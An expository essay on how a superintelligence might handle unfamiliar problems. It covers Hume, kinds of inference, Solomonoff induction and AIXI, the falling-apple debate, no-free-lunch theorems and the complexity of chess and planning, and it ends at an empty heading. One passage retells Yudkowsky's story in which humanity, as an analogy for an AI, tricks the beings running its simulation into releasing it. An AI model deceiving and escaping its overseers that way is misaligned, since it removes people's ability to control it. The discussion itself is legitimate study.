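# First-principles reasoning and learned heuristics: how a superintelligence would handle problems unlike any it was trained on

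## What does it mean to solve a problem from first principles?

To solve a problem from first principles is to derive the answer from stated laws, definitions and observations, in steps that someone can check one at a time. People and machines solve most problems with learned heuristics instead. A learned heuristic is a shortcut from a situation to a judgement or action, acquired through training, that works in conditions like those of the training. A driver uses one when braking for a ball rolling into the road before working out that a child may follow it, and a chess program uses one when it scores a position without playing out the game. The difference between the two methods matters mainly when an agent meets conditions it never trained on, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how well a very capable reasoner could handle such conditions by thinking alone.

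The dispute goes back at least to David Hume's *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In its fourth section, Hume imagines Adam, the first man, with perfect powers of reason and no experience. Hume argues that Adam could see that water is clear and fluid and still have no way to tell that he would drown in it. Nor could he work out from a fire's glow and heat that the flames would burn him. Adam's logic is sound, but he lacks a premise that connects fluidity with drowning. He cannot derive one by logic alone, because the idea of water that a man could breathe involves no contradiction.

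Hume held that thought alone can establish relations of ideas, such as the truth that three times five is half of thirty, but not matters of fact. Reason can still draw conclusions from facts learned through experience. Hume's example is the law that the force of a moving body is proportional to the product of its mass and velocity. Given that law, an engineer can use geometry to work out how a machine can make a small force raise a great weight. But people learned the law itself from experience, and "all the abstract reasonings in the world" could not have brought them a step closer to it. What physicists and engineers now call first-principles reasoning nearly always combines experience and reasoning in this way, starting from principles that summarize past observations.

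Hume noticed why people overrate the role of reason. Logic alone doesn't tell us that a billiard ball will move when another strikes it, since the first ball could just as well bounce straight back, or both could stop dead. People who have watched billiards still feel they could have predicted the result by reason alone, because habit, where it is strongest, "even conceals itself". So a reasoner's impression that it derived something from scratch is weak evidence that it did. This caution applies to AI systems too, because the human writing they are trained on already describes many such collisions.

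IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, a reference page of the engineers' professional association, gives the usual definition of a superintelligence as an artificial system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of such systems, uses a slightly stricter definition, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Both definitions compare the system with people, so a system could meet either one and still fall well short of an ideal reasoner. Neither specifies whether the system's advantage would lie in reasoning, in heuristics or in how much it knows.

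A superintelligence would not start with as little knowledge as Adam. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible, since every inference has to build on earlier ones. The essay doesn't prove a claim that strong, but any system people are likely to build will begin with a large part of the human scientific record. A reasoner who knows some physiology can work out that water drowns people without seeing it happen. The practical question is therefore how much a system can infer from the premises it already has.

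### Validity, soundness and three kinds of inference

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold can travel in time, so all toasters can travel in time. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so getting better at making valid inferences does not by itself protect a reasoner from false premises. Invalid reasoning can also reach a true conclusion, as in "All popes live in the Vatican, John Paul II lived in the Vatican, so John Paul II was a pope." Checking only the final answer would miss this error.

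Checkable steps like these are deductions. Following the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, describes deduction, induction and abduction by their inputs and outputs. Deduction takes a rule and a case and returns a result. If Adam knows that whatever keeps air from the lungs kills a man, and that water does so, he can deduce the danger without going in. Induction takes cases and results and returns a rule, as Adam might after watching a number of animals drown. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain a surprising result. It takes a rule and a result and returns the case that would account for the result, or a new rule. If Adam finds a goat dead and unmarked on a river bank, he may suspect that it drowned.

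Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that induction and abduction both go beyond what their premises contain, and that further information can overturn either. For example, someone who knows that Tim and Harry had a terrible row sees them jogging together and concludes that they have made up. If the observer then learns that they are former business partners with money still to settle, the conclusion loses its support, even though every earlier premise is still true. Most conclusions an agent draws in an unfamiliar environment will be of this kind, so it needs a way to track which ones to withdraw.

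### Heuristics as stored reasoning

Heuristics can come from reasoning and also be used in it, as multiplication shows. A child first finds seven eights by adding eight to itself. Later she memorises the table and recalls the answer without working it out. When she multiplies 347 by 86 on paper, she uses the memorised products in a longer, explicit procedure. Doing the reasoning once and reusing the result is called amortisation. For a machine, this means doing the reasoning during training so that later answers are quick.

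The term came into cognitive science from work on probability. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that compute in advance so that they can answer a wide range of questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked whether people do something similar. They told 146 participants about an army whose officers an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior has defected and 0.3 if the superior is loyal, and the general at the top defects with probability 0.5. One question was about whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what his two subordinates had done. A harder question was about whether the general had defected, and answering the first question was a step toward answering it.

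A simplified case with the same numbers shows how reusing a result saves work. If both subordinates defected, the probability that their superior did too is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Someone who remembers that result needs only one more step to calculate the probability that the general defected, 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.64, instead of starting over. When participants answered the easier question first, Gershman and Goodman could partly predict their answers to the harder one from their earlier answers (a correlation of 0.28). They found no significant correlation when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, answering the easier question first also made people faster. The effect is modest and the task artificial, but the results suggest that people reuse earlier answers, including their own slightly wrong ones, instead of deriving everything again.

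The same idea applies loosely to language models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats a trained model's short correct answer as the result of deliberation done during training, and the long chains of reasoning that some models write before answering as deliberation done again for each query. The paper offers this as an analogy and doesn't use the term in its technical statistical sense. Search, meaning generating and comparing possible steps or plans while solving a problem, belongs with the deliberation that is repeated for each query.

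Many heuristics come from experience and contain no reasoning. In Hume's example, a child who has touched a candle flame keeps her hand away from candles afterward, without going through any argument. To an observer, her caution looks much like her fluency with the times table. But seven times eight is fifty-six under any laws of physics, whereas her rule about candles is good only where flames burn.

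Gershman and Goodman point out that because memory is limited, an agent benefits from keeping the results it needs often and discarding those it rarely needs. An agent that does this well will have the fewest stored results for situations it has hardly ever met.

### Four kinds of novelty

A problem can be unfamiliar in several ways. A chess player might reach a position that has never occurred before. The task is new, but she knows the rules and can see everything she needs to find the best move. If the organisers instead announce before the game that knights will move like bishops, the rules are new, but she knows what they are and can still, in principle, deduce everything. Out of habit, though, she will keep seeing threats that no longer exist, and she has to overrule those impressions.

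The problem is harder if the organisers change how the knights move and tell no one. She must first notice that something is off, then find out what changed by trying moves and watching which ones the arbiter allows. Deduction can help her choose an informative move, but she still has to try it. Researchers now put AI systems in the same position with altered-law worlds, simulated environments whose physical laws they have changed and concealed. Hume wrote that the course of nature may change without any contradiction, and that something that looks like snow might taste of salt or burn like fire. He added that if the past may be no rule for the future, all experience becomes useless. That holds for a world whose laws never settle. If the laws are different but stable, a reasoner can still learn them from new experience, even though its old experience misleads it.

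The remaining kind of novel problem requires a concept the agent does not have. Mercury's orbit was such a problem for nineteenth-century astronomers. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an unseen planet as the cause, and observers soon found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was slightly off as well, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The same inference failed the second time because the true explanation, curved spacetime, was not among the candidates. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described this hazard as picking "the best of a bad lot," since choosing the best available hypothesis is reliable only if a good one is available.

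Calling the missing ability "abduction" does not explain how anyone exercises it. Peirce thought abduction was the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, and he gave it this form: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that the new idea, A, already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have had it before the inference began. Peirce's form shows when a hypothesis is worth testing but doesn't explain where it came from.

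### What the reasoner needs

In all these cases, an agent needs correct premises, enough evidence, enough computation, and reliability over many steps to reason its way to a solution. Adam fails because he lacks the premises. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* illustrates the need for evidence with the example of a person who has three siblings, the first male and the second female. Given only these facts, no intelligence, however great, can guess the third sibling's sex with better than roughly even odds, because the facts don't contain that information.

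Even with complete information, a reasoner may not have enough computation to solve a problem. A map and a list of cities fully determine the shortest route through all of them, but checking every possible route through a couple of hundred cities would take far longer than the age of the universe. Better methods exist, so how serious this obstacle is depends on the problem and on how precise the answer must be.

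Reliability is the easiest requirement to overlook. Zahavy recounts how, in 1913, Einstein's collaborator Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations for general relativity but set them aside because he wrongly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law in the weak, static case. This single mistake, in the middle of a long and mostly excellent derivation, delayed the theory by two years. It came from an assumption about static fields, so the episode could equally be an example of a faulty premise.

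The four can only partly substitute for one another. Extra evidence can expose a false premise. Extra computation allows more checking, which improves reliability, but no amount of it will reveal the sex of the third sibling.

Optimists about pure reasoning hold that a sufficiently capable mind could manage with very little evidence and hardly any practice. They think a few observations, mathematics and a good prior (the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence) settle most of what it has to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, once claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. Sceptics hold that premises worth reasoning from come from long experience or from inventive leaps that deduction cannot replace. They also hold that limits on computation and accuracy would stop the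 reasoner long before it had used up its evidence.

Both sides can cite real cases. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the mathematics of scoring predictions by logarithms was known long before ChatGPT. Someone who knew it could have guessed that this was a good way to train a predictor. In this case theory came before practice, although the theory concerned what Hume called a relation of ideas. How capable a machine trained that way on internet text would be was a matter of fact, and people had to build one to find out.

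People draw different lessons from general relativity. Millican (2007), in his introduction to *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, says the success of relativity theory vindicates Hume's view that science must proceed by experiment and not by a priori speculation. Zahavy argues that induction had almost nothing to work on, because Newtonian gravity faced no empirical crisis when Einstein set out to replace it, and that deduction could not have produced the axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Einstein did need very little new evidence, which supports optimists about first-principles reasoning. But he had more than two centuries of older evidence, already summarized in the laws of Newton and Maxwell, and the theory still took him from 1907 to 1915.

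## How much can an ideal reasoner infer from very little evidence?

Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple comes from his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second, in a sequence that looks regular only from Earth. Each star becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, so people read the sequence as a binary message. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits.

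Physicists and cryptographers work on the message for years and narrow the possibilities to two theories. Either the bits depict objects in a five-dimensional space, or they encode a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. Ten years later the stars flicker again. The first 128 bits of the new grid settle the question, because they fit small movements of the objects but none of the leading automaton theories. A third grid shows how the movements are changing and leads to a major revision of the equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as people expected. Over the following ages humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation, studies the psychology of the not very intelligent beings who run it, and tricks them into letting it out. In Yudkowsky's analogy, humanity represents an AI and the beings running the simulation represent us.

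A story can't show that such a feat is possible, since its author decides whether the message makes sense. Its underlying argument is that people set the limit on what can be learned from data far too low, near what they would learn from it themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit but compares it to the power output of a supernova, which is finite but far more than a fireproof suit could withstand.

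The apple passage is part of the story's moral, in which Yudkowsky writes that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of sensory data. The superintelligence watching the apple is Bayesian, meaning that it correctly revises the probability of every hypothesis as data arrive. The third frame matters because two frames give a speed and three give an acceleration. Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence might think of general relativity from the first frame alone, if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends. He claims only that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and allows that Newtonian mechanics might dominate it.

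How bold this claim is depends on what qualifies a theory for consideration and how much weight the theory then carries. Yudkowsky compares his fictional scientists to a mathematical ideal, Solomonoff induction, which defines both exactly.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, every hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of data. Before any data arrive, a program of L bits gets a weight of 2^-L, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. As the data come in, the reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees with them. To predict the next bit, it adds the weights of the surviving programs that print a 0 next, does the same for those that print a 1, and compares the totals. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces the method to Epicurus's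 advice to keep every explanation that fits and to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A program that prints 01 forever might take 10 bits, and one that prints 01010101 followed by endless ones might take 20. (Both lengths are invented.) The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two programs, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 that a 0 comes next.

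If a program of K bits generates the data, a reasoner that always bets on the heavier side makes at most K mistakes. Each time it bets wrongly, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after E mistakes at most 2^-E remains. The true program is never discarded and keeps its weight of 2^-K, so E cannot be larger than K. If the program is 8,000 bits long, or one kilobyte, the reasoner makes at most 8,000 mistakes, however much data it sees.

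This guarantee covers predictions but not explanations. If two programs print the same pixels, their relative weights never change, even if one contains Newton's laws and the other Einstein's.

The value of K also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the standard result that changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. This constant hardly matters over a long run of data, but it may matter more than anything else when data is very scarce, because a reasoner whose shortest correct program is longer than m bits is not guaranteed to make fewer than m mistakes.

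Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting with an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. Before each move, AIXI calculates the reward each program would return for every possible plan. It averages each plan's rewards using the programs' weights, then takes the first step of the plan with the highest average. It then discards the programs that the new observation contradicts and repeats the process.

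No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI. To find the right weights, a computer would have to determine which programs ever print the data, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will finish or run forever. An algorithm can converge on Solomonoff's probabilities in the limit, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that it may not get closer at every step, so nobody can tell how far off its current estimate is. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm converges on AIXI even in the limit, though one does converge on a version that requires only nearly optimal actions. Both ideals set an upper limit on what anyone could infer, ignoring how much computation this would take.

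### What three frames can distinguish

Yudkowsky accepts that a reasoner cannot expect each new bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If the reasoner thinks the next bit will be a 1 with probability p, it expects to eliminate a share of 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. A bit can eliminate more than half only if its value was unlikely. Separating N equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least log2 N bits on average. In the game of twenty questions, for example, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million.

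By this measure, a webcam supplies plenty of data. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million. In the later debate over the story, one participant guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) of Python code.

Bits help a reasoner choose between hypotheses, though, only if their likely values differ under those hypotheses. Most of those 22 million bits record the apple's skin, the background and sensor noise, and they do little to distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's. At a distance r from a mass M, the relativistic corrections to Newtonian gravity are of the order of GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is about 7 × 10^-10, so the correction to a fall of one metre is about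 a nanometre. If the camera's view is a metre high and a thousand pixels tall, each pixel covers a millimetre, about a million times the size of the correction.

At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest has dropped about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third, so three frames would show only a small part of a one-metre fall. If the reasoner can place the apple to the nearest pixel, it can estimate the acceleration to within several per cent, which is far too coarse to detect a change of one part in a billion. Even if it did detect one, a slightly different value of g, the strength of gravity at that spot, would explain the change just as well, and the reasoner has to estimate g from the same frames.

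More footage improves precision slowly, because precision grows with the square root of the number of independent measurements. Improving it a millionfold takes about a trillion measurements. A single measurement of a one-metre fall gives something like a trillionth of a bit of information about which theory is right.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after seeing the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one theory than under the other. For three frames of a falling apple, that multiplier is almost exactly 1, so the odds barely change. If general relativity takes 10 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, its odds are about 1 to 1,024 both before and after the frames. If it takes 100 more, they are about 1 to 10^30. If it takes fewer bits, general relativity is ahead from the start, and the frames add almost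 nothing to its lead.

An ideal Solomonoff reasoner already considers every computable theory before it sees a single frame. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true of this reasoner, but the apple is irrelevant. The claim becomes interesting for a reasoner that can consider only a limited number of theories, because it needs a reason to include general relativity among them.

### The dispute over the apple

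The most detailed rebuttal is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, namely that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame plus the grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal defends this reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames give the AI knowledge it could use.

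titotal grants that the first few images teach an enormous amount. From two views of a slightly rotated apple, an AI might work out that there are objects and that they exist in three dimensions, and a third could put it on the way to a theory of acceleration. After that the returns shrink quickly, since frame 21 adds little to the first twenty. Extra resolution doesn't necessarily help either. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records hardly more than a toy camera would.

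The next objection is that falling apples look like evidence against Newton's theory that all masses attract one another, because two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other. At half a metre apart, two apples of 0.1 kilograms each attract with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each of them just over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

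The webcam shows things accelerating downward at the same rate, which many laws would produce. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, the AI has to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of view. titotal also reveals that the two pictures in the essay, an apple and a field of grass, are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity, so any law that someone could program is a candidate.

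Readers on the forum LessWrong made three kinds of reply, one of which concerned description length. titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default and demanded evidence for anything else. One reader replied that Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the inverse-square law under everyday conditions, Einstein's to a very close approximation, so observing that law would favour neither. To a mind that knew the mathematics of curved spaces as well as people know that of flat ones, the reader argued, Einstein's equation might be just as short. titotal answered that Newton's formula needs far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant downward force. The reader objected that this confuses how simple a law is with how easily a computer can simulate it.

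The objection is right that Solomonoff's weights ignore running time, but a Solomonoff hypothesis is a program that prints the data, so the code that turns the equation into pixels adds to its length. titotal later conceded that general relativity may well be the simplest theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations and the constancy of the speed of light. An AI with three pictures knows none of that. The reader declined to defend the three-frame claim.

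Other readers thought titotal had focused on the wrong part of the picture. A real photograph records shadows, coloured fringes from the lens and the way light scatters in the apple's skin. From these a reasoner might infer the laws of light, and then relativity. Light does look more promising, since its effects are many pixels wide. titotal replied that a webcam records only three totals per point, for red, green and blue, and that the AI would not know which wavelengths the filters let through. Maxwell's equations also describe electric charges, currents and magnets, and a picture of an apple contains very little information about those.

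In a related reply, a reader argued that apples need chemistry and chemistry needs something close to our physics, so a reasoner might infer the physics from the existence of the apple. titotal responded that the computer-generated apple had needed no chemistry. The reader answered that a program able to draw such an apple is more complicated than the laws of physics. That may be true, but producing an image of an apple from the laws of physics would also require more than the laws themselves.

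Bridge rules are the part of a hypothesis that links physical laws to what the observer receives. To print three frames of webcam video, a program must describe the laws and also a planet, an apple, a lamp or a sun, a lens, a sensor and a file format. One commenter argued, without deriving a figure, that these take far more bits to describe than the laws do. Because AIXI penalises every bit equally, it might prefer complicated laws with simple bridge rules to the true laws with long bridge rules. Another commenter guessed, also without a derivation, that a megabyte would be enough for the bridge rules and that a gigabyte of video would plausibly let AIXI find the right physics.

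Bridge rules matter less for choosing between Newton and Einstein than for choosing between either of them and no physics at all. Two programs that use the same planet, lamp and camera differ only in their laws, so the megabyte they share cancels out of the odds. A program that just draws a red disc 5 pixels lower in the second frame and another 17 lower in the third doesn't need that megabyte, so it could well be the shortest program that fits three frames. A longer video with other objects in it would count against the disc-drawing program because, unlike a program with real laws, it would need a new patch for every new event.

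### No free lunch, and the shape of the prior

Everything above assumes that simple hypotheses deserve more weight. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, show that if all possible problems get equal weight instead, every learning algorithm has the same average performance on cases it has not yet seen. Suppose an apple can either fall or float on each of three days, and all eight possible histories are equally likely. Once it has fallen on the first two days, two histories remain. It falls on the third day in one and floats in the other, so the chance that it falls is still one half. The same holds for any number of days and any method of prediction.

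*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the theorems as a formal version of worries that go back to Hume. One of its examples concerns cross-validation, the usual way to choose between prediction methods, in which a scientist holds back some of the data, tests each method on it, and keeps the best. A scientist who keeps the worst method instead does just as well on average over all possible problems, when wins and losses are weighted by their size.

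Wolpert uses the uniform average to find out where an algorithm's success comes from, without suggesting that all problems really are equally likely. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of how well it does on each problem multiplied by the probability of meeting that problem. Success therefore depends on how well the algorithm fits the problems it is likely to meet. To explain that success, one has to say which problems are more likely, and not just that some are, because for every non-uniform distribution that suits an algorithm there are others on which it does correspondingly badly.

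The conditions for a perfect tie are also very strict. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that if every problem in a set is equally likely, all optimisation algorithms perform equally on average only when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which input goes with which output always produces another problem in the set. Maps of hills don't meet this condition, because shuffling the altitudes on one nearly always produces noise, in which walking uphill doesn't help in finding the highest point. Igel and Toussaint argue that the classes of problems people care about are unlikely to be closed in this way.

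A uniform prior assumes that the world is almost pure noise, so it is a poor fit for a world with laws. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues along similar lines against reading the no free lunch theorems as a verdict on general intelligence. Wolpert replies that such work assumes a particular prior and then shows that the prior favours some algorithms. Both sides accept the mathematics. Assuming simplicity seems safe for an agent that has already seen many regularities, even if it arrives in a place with different laws, provided those laws are also simple and stable.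 The agent would still have to find out which simple laws apply there.

### Priors that evidence never corrects

A poor prior causes a passive predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes, but it can do permanent damage to an agent that chooses its own actions. Leike and Hutter proved this with what they call the dogmatic prior. A universal prior must give some positive weight to every computable environment, but the rest of the weight can be distributed in many ways. They pick an arbitrary rule of behaviour and put most of the weight on an environment that acts normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the agent breaks it once.

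While the agent obeys, this environment produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary mixture of environments, so nothing the agent observes can make it less sure of the punishment. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure. If rewards range from 0 to 1, it can expect at most about 0.01 from disobeying. As long as it expects more than that from obeying, AIXI obeys and remains 99 per cent sure. Even an intelligent villager can be in the same position if he is sure that anyone who leaves the valley will die. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent with a mistaken fear of this kind might never try the one experiment that would correct it.

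Leike and Hutter conclude that no guarantee about the choice of language, like the one for prediction, can exist for AIXI. They also find that a popular measure of machine intelligence depends on the language. The measure averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simple ones more weight. AIXI scores close to the minimum under some languages, and any computable rule of behaviour can score close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it.

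These theorems show that bad priors exist, but not that they are common or that training would produce one. Leike and Hutter designed theirs to fail. Another of their constructions makes every action look equally good over a fixed lifetime, but even the shortest program in its language is longer than that lifetime, and they call it unnatural. They also mention remedies, such as making the agent explore more than its expected rewards would justify. But exploring is risky where some mistakes are fatal, and nobody has found a language neutral enough to settle the choice of prior.

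### Can a superintelligence start from nothing?

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, written partly in response to titotal, centres its case against a superintelligence that begins with zero knowledge on the question of where a good prior comes from. The essay grants, for the sake of argument, that a few images of an apple contain enough information to discover gravity, but it denies that any system could extract that information. If every inference has to build on earlier ones, there must be some smallest number of steps from ignorance to a theory of gravity, and a system that skips steps must already have known something that let it skip them.

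A system could start with the right inductive bias, meaning the built-in tendencies that make a learner consider some hypotheses before others, but the essay argues that this bias is itself a form of knowledge. Early neural networks for vision, for instance, processed an image through a small sliding window, which made them treat an object the same way wherever it appeared. If engineers set a network's millions of numbers at random and, by impossible luck, hit on exactly the values that training would have produced, the network would have all the trained network's knowledge without having learned anything. In practice, someone has to design such knowledge or some process has to learn it.

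Solomonoff's reasoner is a mathematical counterexample to the essay's claim of impossibility, although nobody could build it. It is well defined even though it starts with no observations, only a general preference for short programs. The essay also gives no estimate of the smallest number of steps, which leaves open whether a fast computer would need a second or a century. The part about inductive bias is stronger. It fits the no-free-lunch theorems, since a learner can do well on little data only if its expectations already suit the world.

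How much built-in knowledge that takes is an open question, and it may be less than the essay first suggested. One reader pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which roughly limits what a baby inherits through its genes, yet a baby goes on to learn language and a fair amount of physics. The essay's author replied that a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, so the real total could be larger, but eventually agreed that the information needed to specify a human could be very small, even though evolution took billions of years to find it.

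## If the rules are fully known, what does reasoning still cost?

Chess players know all the rules and can see the whole board, so the best move in any position can be deduced. To find it, a player would list her legal moves, her opponent's replies to each, her own answers to those replies, and so on until every line ended in a win, a loss or a draw. She would then work backwards from the endings, assuming that each side always picks its best move. This method is valid, and a short program can implement it, but the number of lines grows so fast that no computer could finish from the opening position.

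### The growth of a search tree

Programmers picture these lines as a tree that branches at every move and ends in leaves. If each position has b legal moves and the program looks d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), the tree has b^d leaves. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead gives 35^8 leaves, or about 2.25 trillion.

In the tests described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, examined 70 million positions a second. At that speed, the 2.25 trillion leaves of a search eight half-moves deep take about nine hours, and a ninth half-move raises this to 13 days. Faster hardware helps little. A computer a trillion times as fast could look fewer than eight half-moves further in the same time, and a game of forty moves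 a side lasts eighty half-moves.

Chess programs can search deeper than this because they skip most of the tree. Suppose White has found a move that keeps her a pawn ahead whatever Black does. She then considers a second move and sees that one of Black's replies wins her queen. She can reject the second move without looking at the other 34 replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than her first. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two scores the program updates as it searches, which record the best result each side can already guarantee.

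Pruning saves the most when the program happens to look at the best moves first. It then has to confirm that the best line is worth what it seems, by checking one good move for White against every Black reply, and that White can't do better, by checking every White move against one good reply. Each check covers 35^4 leaves, and they share one leaf, so the total is 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. At Stockfish's speed that takes a twentieth of a second instead of nine hours.

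If the program looks at the worst moves first, it prunes nothing and has to examine all 2.25 trillion leaves, but it arrives at the same value for the position. A rule of thumb such as "try captures first" can therefore speed up a valid procedure without changing its result. If knights now moved like bishops, a program with the new rules and its old ordering habits would still find the right move, but it would take longer. Programs can also work out an order during the search. Many search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and use the results of each search to order the moves in the next. The shallow searches add little time because the deepest search takes most of it.

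Heuristics are riskier when they score the positions where the search stops. Hardly any game ends within eight half-moves, so the program has to score unfinished positions, for example by counting the pieces. Pruning doesn't change the result of a search, but inaccurate scores can make it wrong. A program that still used a knight's old value after the rule change could choose a bad move even if it calculated perfectly.

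### What the complexity results establish

A game with a large tree of possible moves can still be easy. The mathematician Fraenkel (2006) makes this point with nim, in which players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Games of nim of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, yet anyone can learn to play perfectly without searching the tree. The player writes each heap's size in binary and leaves the opponent with heaps in which every column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the player makes it even by reducing the 3 to 1 (001).

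Chess could have a similar shortcut that nobody has found, but Fraenkel thinks it unlikely because of a theorem about larger boards. As *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) recounts, Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White has a forced win is EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size. EXPTIME is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the problem's size. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, because an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for all the others. An efficient method here is one whose running time grows only polynomially, for instance as the square or cube of the size. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXPTIME have no such method, so generalised chess has none for a superintelligence to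 find.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives a similar result for planning. It uses a simple language in which the world is a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, such as the door being unlocked, and effects, such as the robot being in the kitchen. A hundred facts allow 2^100 states of the world, about 10^30. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

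Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. For actions with just one of each, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, were still investigating whether every solvable problem has a short plan. Plans can be long even when they are easy to find. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a simple rule gives each next move, but moving 64 discs takes about 1.8 × 10^19 moves, or nearly 600 billion years at one move per second.

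These theorems concern the worst case as problems grow without limit, so they leave a lot open about any particular problem. Ordinary chess, for example, has a fixed board size, so a finite table could in principle list the best move for every position. Many instances of a hard problem are also easy. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions, and no known method solves every case efficiently. With 250 variables there are about 10^75 choices, yet standard solvers often need only seconds or minutes. Bylander also identified restrictions that make planning tractable. An agent that makes its own plans can take advantage of this by favoring plans whose consequences it can work out.

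Typical cases aren't always easy, though. Much internet encryption relies on the apparent difficulty of factoring the product of two large random primes. An agent's opponent can also choose hard cases on purpose.

### The fastest algorithm for everything

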